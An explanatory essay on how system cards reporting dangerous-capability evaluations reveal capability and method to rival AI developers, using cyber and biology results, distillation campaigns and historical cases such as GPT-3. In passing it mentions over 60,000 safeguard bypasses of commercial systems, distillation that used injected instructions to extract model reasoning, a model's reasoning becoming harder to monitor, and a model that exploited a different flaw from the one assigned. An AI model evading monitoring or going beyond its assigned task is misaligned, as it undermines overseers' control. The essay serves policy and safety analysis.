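# How published dangerous-capability evaluations reveal capability levels to rival AI developers

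## What do AI developers publish about dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or assist with a biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and publish part of the results. Most of the testing covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research. Developers test for AI research ability because a model that could do most of the work of building its successor might speed up development beyond anyone's ability to oversee it.

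These tests resemble the ordinary benchmarks that companies use to advertise their models. The model attempts a set of tasks, and the developer counts the successes. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, a benchmark usually measures whether a model can perform a task, while a dangerous-capability evaluation needs to measure how that performance changes a credible route to harm. A good score on laboratory problems that defeat beginners would therefore be much stronger evidence of danger than a perfect score on textbook virology, since a would-be attacker can read the textbook.

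Developers publish the results of dangerous-capability evaluations in a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers, including Google, call it a model card. A developer's safety framework is its written policy that ties levels of dangerous capability, called capability thresholds, to required safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, uses two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new one.

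In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release and report publicly on capabilities and limitations. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a larger and more international group pledged to write safety frameworks for severe risks. Legislators have since started to make publication mandatory. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), California's SB 53 and similar acts in New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results no later than the day they deploy a new model.

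### One result, layer by layer

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, together with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra was the first model that the company placed at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The card's cyber section is a good example because it includes nearly every layer of a published result.

Each evaluation starts with a set of tasks. Many cyber tests follow the pattern of "capture the flag" contests, in which the model must exploit a security flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI used several task sets. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser. The model receives the source code, a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, and has to build a working attack. Sandbox Bench, a private set, has 22 targets, and the software's maintainers knew of only one of the flaws in it. Irregular, an outside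 security company, ran a third set, FrontierCyber, with 226 challenges in real software and hardware. OpenAI's own experts also ran Astra without human help against a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel.

The card then reports scores of 100% on ExploitBench, 10 of 22 on Sandbox Bench, and 86 of 226 on FrontierCyber. The ExploitBench score is the least informative, because OpenAI suspects that Astra had met many of the flaws it tests in its training data. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw from memory, and broke in through that one. OpenAI responded with a new version of the test that contains only flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. A reader who saw the scores without the task set would probably take the 100% as the most important result.

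Interpreting a score also requires a baseline. In the cyber section, the usual baseline is Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 34 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and one of the 22 Sandbox Bench targets. The biology section uses human baselines as well. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, 36 experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert, and Astra scored 55.78%. Comparing a model with experts helps in assessing danger because it indicates whether the model could substitute for skill that an attacker lacks. Comparison with the previous model mostly indicates how fast the developer is progressing.

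Elicitation means the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. In the browser test, Astra ran inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, with web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could supervise for safety but not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the commercial product's defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI describes all its scores as a lower bound, since more prompting, longer runs or fine-tuning might draw out more ability. Elicitation details also include cost. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per solved challenge was about a third of Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

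Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than inability. Astra scored 63.33% on a 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold. A cleaner way to measure capability is to test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. OpenAI did this for its biology tests at the Critical level, and the difference was small. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses enter which animal cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42, both well under the threshold of 0.75.

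Cyber evaluations run with a model's safeguards on can reveal nothing about what the model can do. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security professionals, to a small group of approved customers. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, cites that model's card as showing that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused every task on a set of known flaws in common server software, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%.

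Besides scores, OpenAI publishes a judgement of whether a model meets a capability threshold. A model meets its Critical cyber threshold if it can either find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. No single percentage settles whether a model meets the threshold, and the evidence for Astra was mixed. Astra broke into the browser and the kernel unaided, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the threshold.

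That reading seems reasonable and cautious, but it is still a judgment. The biology section looks more mechanical because it gives a numerical threshold for each test, but OpenAI calls the thresholds "indicative" and says the newer ones are hard to set. It set the thresholds for three of the four Critical-level tests partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

Finally, developers describe their safeguards. Some apply to internal deployment, the developer's own use of the model, often before or without public release. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints (the saved copies of the model), isolated its workloads more strictly, and began monitoring every task in which the model uses tools, with staff on call who can stop it. For outside users, it added real-time inspection of the model's reasoning and actions and withheld the most dangerous functions. Android Central's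 *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that at launch the model was limited to defensive work such as secure code review, and that it was blocked from writing exploits until trusted users could gain access through a separate programme.

### How much detail each developer gives

Few developers publish all of these layers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety twice a year, lists what each one discloses. Its summer 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June, so it covers the generation of models before Astra. The table below condenses the institute's cybersecurity entries for the five American developers, with what each disclosed about elicitation.

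| Developer and model | Cyber tests in the card | Threshold judgement | Elicitation disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Two public benchmarks (35 and 1,507 tasks), attacks on Firefox, an outside test by the UK's AI Security Institute | No framework decision applies to cyber; ability "roughly similar" to the previous model | Attempts per task, tools; helpful-only versions in biology and AI research tests |
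| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Contest challenges, 15 simulated networks, research on hardened targets, outside tests by Irregular and by British and US government institutes | High, below Critical | Attempts per task, tools; versions with reduced refusals for outside testers |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 skill challenges, a harder set of multi-stage attacks, outside tests | Above the early-warning line, below the capability threshold | Extended reasoning mode, tools; much of the detail is in a report on the previous model |
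| Meta, Muse Spark | Knowledge questions, contest and real-world challenges, social engineering | Moderate risk | Up to 30 attempts per task, tools; helpful-only versions in biology, chemistry and social engineering |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Two public benchmarks | None | A version without safeguards |

Developers differ widely in how much they publish. Meta spends 19 pages on chemical and biological risk, while xAI covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in two pages and reports nothing on automated AI research. The Institute's panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The three Chinese developers in the index and the French company Mistral publish almost nothing about dangerous capabilities.

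How much a developer publishes can change quickly. When the Future of Life Institute made the same comparison for models of mid-2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and its sister model had 122 pages, 36 of them on frontier risks. OpenAI's card for o3 had 16 pages on those risks, and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro had eight. Meta published one page on them for Llama 4, with no quantitative results, and the Institute found no relevant card for xAI's Grok 3. About a year later, Meta was publishing one of the longer reports in the industry. No law required an increase that large, so it looks like the company's choice.

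The length of a model card is a poor guide to how much a reader can check. The Future of Life Institute did not find that any of the nine developers had commissioned outside experts to verify the company's own dangerous-capability evaluations, as opposed to running separate tests. None of the nine reported a controlled trial of whether its current model helps people do harmful things, although Anthropic had run such trials for its previous model. The Institute acknowledges that its method is limited because companies control what they disclose, so an outsider cannot tell whether a card with little detail reflects limited testing or only limited reporting.

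A score in a thorough card can also mislead. While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber abilities. The published scores therefore measure the model Anthropic chose to release, which may be less capable than one it could build.

### Who reads the results

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it wanted to be transparent with the public and with the safety and security communities. Other people read the document too, and different readers want different things from it.

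The public mostly wants the verdict in plain words and some assurance that the company is keeping its promises. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) provides this in one paragraph on what Astra can do to well-protected systems and what the company has done about it. Governments want to know whether they have to step in, so officials need the threshold judgement, the evidence for it and a description of the safeguards. Sometimes governments do step in. In June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model, citing national security. Researchers care most about method. They want enough detail about the tasks and the elicitation to reproduce a result or find flaws in it, and the admission about ExploitBench is more useful to them than the score.

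Customers and investors read what developers publish to learn about both capability and risk. A bank choosing a security tool wants to know what the model can find and what it will refuse to do. Figures that show a model is dangerous can also help sell it, as the launch of GPT-6 Cyber shows. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* lists the new risk rating alongside 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, all from OpenAI's own account of its product. Analysts read such publications on behalf of investors. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), a technology research firm's note published the day after Astra's release, reports both the model's lead in OpenAI's own benchmark comparisons and the system card's finding that its reasoning had become harder to monitor.

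Rivals, meaning any other organisations that develop frontier models, in the same country or abroad, also read these publications. They want the scores, the comparison with the last model, the cost per success, and any hint of the method behind the results, and they have little use for the assurances. Some rivals now have a safety reason to look as well, because several leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause at dangerous levels of capability, and some of them cite what competitors do as a condition.

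Competitors see the same published results as everyone else. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra are expensive and keep paying customers from using some of the model's capabilities, so the company has to justify them by showing that the danger is real. Irregular's result is good evidence of that, since Astra solved 86 challenges on a hard private test and the previous model, Sol, solved 34. Competitors can also learn from this result that OpenAI has more than doubled its score since previewing Sol in late June, at about a third of the cost per success. If OpenAI had left the numbers out, competitors would have learned less, but everyone else would have had to take the word "Critical" on trust.

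## What can a rival learn from a published result that it could not find out otherwise?

The answer depends mostly on whether the rival can use the model. A rival with access can run its own tests, so a system card only saves it time. A rival without access may have few other sources of information. The answer also depends on what the rival wants to know, because some facts are much easier to find elsewhere than others.

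### Five kinds of information

At its simplest, a report can reveal the level a model has reached. In *GPT-5*, the system card for its flagship model of 2025, OpenAI announced that it would treat the reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry. A rival should read a published level as a minimum, because the developer may have tested a weaker version than it released. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that this happened with o1, an older OpenAI model, whose card gave risk results from an earlier checkpoint.

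A result can also show that a capability is feasible. When OpenAI reported that Astra had broken into a browser and an operating-system kernel without human help, rivals learned that a current model could do that. Such evidence, which researchers call an existence proof, can change what a rival funds even if it reveals nothing about how to build the capability.

A model's result depends partly on elicitation, scaffolding (the software and tools around the model) and training choices, and some reports disclose part of this information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists settings that developers published for their summer 2025 models. One developer gave its model 12 attempts at each hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt worked. On multiple-choice questions about biological risk, it used the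 answer the model gave most often in 32 tries. Rivals can copy such settings immediately, but the settings mostly raise scores without improving the underlying model. Training choices would be more useful to rivals. The GPT-5 card names one, safe-completions, but that method is meant to stop the model from producing disallowed content.

The size and timing of a developer's lead also matter to rivals. Astra's improvement over Sol on FrontierCyber is one example. Anthropic also disclosed its own estimate that its staff were on average four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not yet released to the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure in proposing how companies should report on the models they use themselves. A rival that believed the estimate would conclude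 that Anthropic's next model might arrive sooner than expected.

Finally, a report can reveal strategy. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex, and Anthropic's statement that it used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's own development. Rivals can learn from both disclosures where these companies have used their models, even though neither includes a score.

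### The warning from 2023

Researchers worried about these leaks before many system cards had been published. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued for dangerous-capability evaluations but also listed ways that publishing them could do harm. Some of the authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that would be publishing such evaluations.

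If a developer shares results before deployment, competitors could learn about its coming products, and they might then rush their own releases and spend less time on safety. Dangerous-capability results also often correlate with a model's overall capability, so a competitor could learn from them that it is falling behind and cut corners on safety to catch up.

If dangerous-capability scores correlate with general ability, a developer can't hide how good its model is by publishing only the safety results. The correlation is plausible because building a working attack on a browser requires reading a large body of code, making a plan and recovering from mistakes, and ordinary software engineering takes the same abilities. But it is imperfect. Anthropic tried to reduce the cyber abilities of Opus 4.7 during training, so a rival that judged the whole model by its cyber scores could have underestimated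 it. The prediction that competitors would respond to published results by cutting corners was based on reasoning about incentives, since few such results existed in 2023.

Shevlane and colleagues also worried about the materials behind the results, because other actors could train their models on a published test set of dangerous tasks or reuse elicitation techniques on similar models. They urged the most caution with techniques that had taken creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find.

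One rough proposal is for developers to report serious alignment problems to each other promptly, describing the training only in outline. They would report dangerous capabilities only when a model passed certain thresholds, which could be set high to give away little detail, and would hold back the rest until deployment.

### What a rival can find out for itself

Marginal information is what a rival learns from a report that it could not already find out by other means. Identifying it means asking whether a rival could get each item in the report some other way, and if so, how soon and at what cost. Waiting until deployment to publish makes sense because rivals can then find out much of the same information on their own.

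Without a published result, the most obvious way for a rival to learn what a model can do is to use it. The rival can buy access and run any test it likes, although safeguards will block some of the dangerous ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), cites a competition that found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. A patient rival can therefore see some of what a model does when it doesn't refuse.

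Independent benchmarks give a rough idea of who is ahead. Bengio and colleagues report that, on common benchmarks, open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Anyone can estimate this gap without a system card. Government institutes also publish results, which can inform American companies about Chinese rivals. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reported that CAISSI, the US government's testing institute, assessed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far.

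Rivals can also learn from staff who change jobs and from outside evaluators, who often work for several developers. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that such evaluators could pass on tacit knowledge without meaning to. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think that contracts and access controls can manage the risk. It is hard to estimate how much information passes between companies in these ways, because those involved have little reason to publicise it.

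### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives a rival part of the stronger model's capability, which no system card can do. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

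Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports much larger figures from Anthropic, which now names seven laboratories and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Anthropic says that operators linked to Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its internal reasoning before it answered, and that Alibaba then used the records to fine-tune several versions of its own model, Qwen. Records of reasoning are particularly useful for training because they contain the steps as well as the answer.

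The accusation against Zhipu is the most relevant to dangerous-capability evaluations. Anthropic claims that Zhipu first targeted the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, found the defences too difficult and moved on to the older Opus 4.6. It also claims that Zhipu distilled cyber abilities from American models while developing GLM-5.3. Published cyber scores might help a rival choose its targets, but Zhipu had little need of a system card to guess that Anthropic's most advanced model was worth copying.

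Much of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the accusation. On 8 September the National Security Agency and other US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime was later among the seven laboratories that Anthropic named.

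Distillation is also becoming harder, at least on Claude, where Anthropic claims that its new defences have cut the extraction of reasoning by 90% to 99%. Rivals may have switched to other models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on Astra's outputs to train their latest models. No public technical evidence confirms it.

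Distillation works only on a model that a rival can access, through its own account or somebody else's. A developer that keeps a model inside the company prevents outsiders from distilling, benchmarking or testing it.

### Four cases

The table applies the test to four situations. The ratings in the last column are judgements, not measurements.

| Who can use the model | What a rival can find out for itself | What a report adds | Marginal information |
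|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone (GPT-5) | Most abilities, through its own tests, benchmarks and distillation | The threshold judgement, test settings, results on private test sets | Small |
| Anyone, but the report includes helpful-only scores (Astra, in biology) | The same, except where refusals hide an ability | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Moderate, and only in dangerous areas |
| Selected partners (GPT-6 Cyber) | What partners let slip, and public fixes for flaws the model found | Level, feasibility and the size of the lead | Large |
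| Only the developer's own staff | What leaks or departing staff reveal | Potentially all five kinds, including the fact that the model exists | Largest |

For a released model, the report mostly saves a rival the work of testing. Some results come from private test sets that the rival can't run, but it can build its own tests and compare the model with its own products, which is probably the comparison it cares about most.

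A helpful-only model's published score tells a rival only what the ordinary model's refusals would have hidden. In Astra's biology tests, the helpful-only and ordinary versions scored about the same, so a rival with access to the ordinary model would have learned almost nothing extra. The gap can be much larger in cybersecurity. A rival that tested Astra on the known server flaws would have recorded only refusals. The published score for GPT-6 Cyber showed what a model from the same company could do, which few rivals could have measured themselves.

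A report reveals most about a restricted or internal model, because a rival has no easier way to learn what the model can do. Such a report also tends to arrive earlier, and a rival that learns of a capability months before release can still change its own training plans instead of only responding to a finished product. If dangerous capabilities do correlate with general ones, a single cyber result for an internal model is also evidence about its coding, planning and usefulness in AI research, none of which the rival can test.

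However, a rival can't check a claim about a model it has never used. Developers might exaggerate a capability to impress customers and investors, or play it down to avoid attention from regulators. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports they propose. They point to a recent risk report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For that report, four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) let METR use the strongest models they had in-house. Unfortunately, checks like this help rivals as well as overseers trust what developers publish.

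### Disclosures about internal models

Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that does privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if it is also on sale to the public. They want developers to disclose, among other things, how capable these models are and how much computing power they receive, and they consider what competitors could learn from each disclosure.

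Compute allocation is the most sensitive metric. One proposal is for a developer to publish the share of its internal inference (the computing used to run models rather than train them) that goes to internally deployed models. This would help outsiders judge how quickly AI research is being automated, but it would also reveal how the company divides its resources. Competitors that saw a sudden shift towards internal use might speed up their own automated research. Under the proposal, the developer would therefore publish only rough or normalised figures and give the details to regulators or to third parties under confidentiality agreements.

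Disclosing an internal model's family means saying whether it is, for example, a fine-tuned or distilled version of a public model. Outsiders could use this to infer what safety training the model had received. Competitors could use it to learn about a new pre-training run, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, well before release. One suggestion is to disclose the model family to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay.

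Charnock and colleagues discuss the burden that reporting benchmark scores places on the developer, but name no competitive risk. They propose RE-Bench for AI research engineering and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering, and note that both are difficult to run reliably. To address this, they suggest reporting scores after each major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They add that developers already report these scores when they release a model, and that Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos before releasing it.

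Reporting a score at release reveals little to rivals, because anyone can soon run the same benchmark. The same score for an internal model is close to a direct measurement of the developer's lead, and quarterly scores would show whether that lead was growing. Anthropic's decision to publish shows only that one company once thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

A similar problem affects the authors' shortlist of four disclosures that they believe offer large benefits at minimal risk. Three of them would reveal fairly little about capability to a competitor: the behaviours a developer monitors, its safeguards, and the share of changes to its training pipeline that a human expert reviews. The fourth covers how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones, including any large jump in an area such as cyberattack. Overseers have good reason to want this information,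 but a truthful disclosure would show rivals roughly how far ahead the developer is.

### Publishing the method

Scores and levels show how far a developer has got, but rivals would often get more practical use from a record of how a model did something. Although no study in this area has measured what rivals extract from system cards, *REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) measured something similar for agent traces, the step-by-step logs of an AI agent's reasoning, tool use and results. Companies release traces so that others can check an agent's work, but traces may also expose the private know-how behind it.

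The researchers built 75 long tasks in seven fields, including DNA analysis and code review, and paired them with 154 "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that help an agent do specialised work. They tested six closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with and without the skills. On average, the agents completed 68.0% of the steps without skills and 76.5% with them.

The researchers then tested how much of that gain an agent could recover from the traces without seeing the skills. Turning the traces into a new skill document raised the step score to 73.5%, having several agents refine such documents together raised it to 73.7%, and looking up similar traces to use as examples raised it to 71.8%. These improvements were between 44.7% and 67.1% of the 8.5 points that the real skills had added, which indicates how much of the skills' value leaked through the traces. Hard tasks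 benefited most, gaining 6.5 to 10.5 points, compared with less than 3 on easy ones.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers rewrote the traces with their system, RedAct. It uses a language model to list the formulas, thresholds and tool choices worth protecting, then replaces those details with general descriptions. All three methods then scored slightly below the 68.0% that agents managed with no help. The rewritten traces kept more than 90% of the evidence an auditor would want, such as final answers and tool names. In a comparison on Claude Opus 4.6, a generic rewrite without the list of protected details still let agents that wrote new skill documents recover about half of the skills' value.

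These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to publish evidence without revealing the method, but the setting was favourable. The owner knew which details to protect, and the agents reused the traces on the same tasks that had produced them. A developer that publishes a transcript of its model breaking into a browser may not know which steps a rival would find new. Rewriting also left 29.4% of the protected details in the traces, though these were not enough to help the agents in these tests.

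Elicitation methods pose the same problem in a form closer to system cards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the agenda by Bengio and colleagues, argued that a company or country may find it in its own interest to tell others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse. It added that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system, as opposed to just testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". The 2026 edition leaves this caution out of the corresponding passage and asks evaluators to document their elicitation procedure in their reports.

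Both positions can be right, because a paper can document its procedure at different levels of detail. A reader can judge whether a test was serious from the number of attempts, the tools and the time limit, which most rivals could guess anyway. The details a rival could use are the prompts, the fine-tuning data and the scaffolding code, which another researcher would also need to reproduce the result exactly.

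## Does knowing that a capability exists make it quicker to copy?

Proof that a capability exists can help a rival even if it reveals nothing about the method. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as a weapon's blueprint, from idea hazards, in which a general idea creates risk even without a detailed specification. One of his examples is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He adds that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it.

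A demonstration like this mostly affects decisions about which projects to pursue and how. Research projects can fail for many reasons, and it removes one of the worst, that the goal may be out of reach. A company that learns that a language model has broken into a browser unaided can stop wondering whether the task needs another kind of system. Researchers who already wanted to try it can cite a competitor's success when they ask managers for computing power and staff.

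### A worked example

Suppose a programme costs 10 and pays 25 if it succeeds. The rival's team succeeds 80% of the time if the capability is feasible, and never if it isn't. Since 0.8 times 25 is 20, the programme's expected value is 20 times the probability the rival assigns to the capability being feasible, minus the cost of 10.

A rival that thinks a capability has a 30% chance of being feasible faces an expected value of -4 and doesn't try to copy it. If an announcement raises its estimate to 90%, the expected value becomes +8 and the rival goes ahead. A rival that already believed 70% had an expected value of +4 and would have gone ahead anyway. The announcement changes the decision only for rivals whose estimate was below the break-even point of 50%, though the rise from +4 to +8 might still justify a bigger budget or an earlier start for the second rival. A surprising result should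 therefore matter much more than a routine one, since few developers now doubt that the next model will be somewhat better at hacking than the last.

Published methods lower the cost or raise the chance of success, which helps rivals whether or not they already believed the capability was possible. If the methods cut the cost from 10 to 9, for instance, break-even falls to 45%, so only rivals that were already close to break-even change their decision.

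The example also keeps the payoff fixed, although a company that comes second may earn less. If the payoff fell below about 14, even a rival that was 90% sure the capability was feasible would not try to copy it. An announcement can therefore discourage copying when the first company takes most of the market.

### The atomic bomb

On 12 August 1945, days after dropping two atomic bombs on Japan, the United States released an official history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Smyth Report described the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford, along with the basic physics of fission and chain reactions. The Soviets soon translated it into Russian and studied it closely enough to notice differences between editions. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a US Air Force Academy report, dates the first Soviet atomic test to August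 1949, four years after the American bomb.

Soviet physicists had the idea of an atomic bomb independently, well before Hiroshima, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium committee in April 1940, according to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*. The work stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. The political leaders were harder to convince. *Soviet Nuclear Espionage in the USA during World War II*, a journal article, reports that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov thought atomic bombs would matter relatively little in a full-scale war. After Hiroshima, Stalin could no longer deny that the weapon was a real threat, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* In the worked example, the belief that matters is that of whoever controls the budget.

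Soviet spies were also collecting information on the American project. The four years therefore reflect the demonstration, the Smyth Report, espionage and the Soviets' own physics, and there is no good way to tell how much each contributed.

### GPT-3

The best-documented case in AI is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in a May 2020 paper. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier's report for Rethink Priorities, traces how similar models spread, using public sources and conversations with about 30 experts. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 deliberately, came 23 months after publication.

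Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but had not realized how useful such models were or how predictably they would improve with size. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

He estimated the effect of published methods separately. The table gives his figures, with 90% intervals in brackets. EleutherAI is a research collective that tried to replicate GPT-3 but produced only a much smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B. Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses for a training run.

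| Information | Whom it affected | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| That GPT-3 existed and worked | DeepMind and Google | Work sped up by 6 months (1–18) |
| Hyperparameters, which OpenAI published | Anyone replicating GPT-3 | 8% of compute cost saved (1–20%) |
| The same hyperparameters | EleutherAI | Project shortened by 1 month (0–3) |
| Training code, which was not openly available | EleutherAI | Project delayed by 2 months (1–6) |
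| The same code | Meta | Project delayed by 2 weeks (1–6) |
| Large datasets and the code to process them, also not available | EleutherAI | Project delayed by 4 weeks (1–10) |

The leading companies benefited from knowing that GPT-3 worked, while smaller groups benefited more from the details. Cottier did not think that anything OpenAI published about GPT-3 beyond the basic insight made much difference to Google or DeepMind. Both the companies and the smaller groups still had to pay for compute. He estimated that compute cost $49 million for GPT-3, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, and $6 million for OPT-175B, which was still more than most academic groups could afford.

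The six-month figure is uncertain. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the same study, Cottier supported it partly with an estimate that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than the field expected. The 11 months is a weighted average of three estimates: about 25 months from the average trend in training compute, two months from a version of the trend that allowed for unusually large models, and a year from one researcher's recollection. Different weights would have changed the result substantially.

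Cottier also could not tell whether the speed-up came from the publication, insider knowledge or the excitement afterwards. Much of that excitement began only when people with access to the model posted demonstrations on Twitter. In an interview, Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after Irving joined in October 2019, "but GPT-3 did add an organizational push". DeepMind seems like the rival at 70%, which was already going ahead and then moved faster.

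The GPT-3 paper showed both a result and how to get it, which was to train a familiar kind of model with far more compute and data. Some researchers therefore argued that the paper was riskier than the model. A cyber score showing that a model can attack a hardened browser is less instructive, because the ability could come from scale, specialised training or better tools.

A demonstration can redirect rivals' efforts even when they already have much of the technology. By the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese organisations had built at least two models in GPT-3's class, ERNIE 3.0 Titan and Yuan 1.0. But *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes Chinese commentators asking why the breakthroughs weren't happening in China, and laboratories rushing to release their own models. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China a month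 before the launch, so it is hard to say how much of the rush was due to ChatGPT.

### Results without a published method

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than any earlier program. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, reports that a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months. The team knew only the outline of the architecture, because DeepMind didn't publish the specifics or the training methods until the day the team's own paper came out. The team's program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. This is one of the cleaner tests of whether knowing that a capability exists makes it quicker to copy, although even the outline probably saved the team a lot of searching.

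Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory makes a breakthrough and others, realising they can do it too, put much more effort into it. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 without publishing how it was trained. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a machine-learning benchmark, dates the first capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to four months later. Open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

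Several other laboratories also followed o1 within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented the idea within two weeks of the announcement. Lower cost probably explains much of the speed, since a developer could add reasoning to an existing model, while matching GPT-4 meant paying for a very large training run from scratch.

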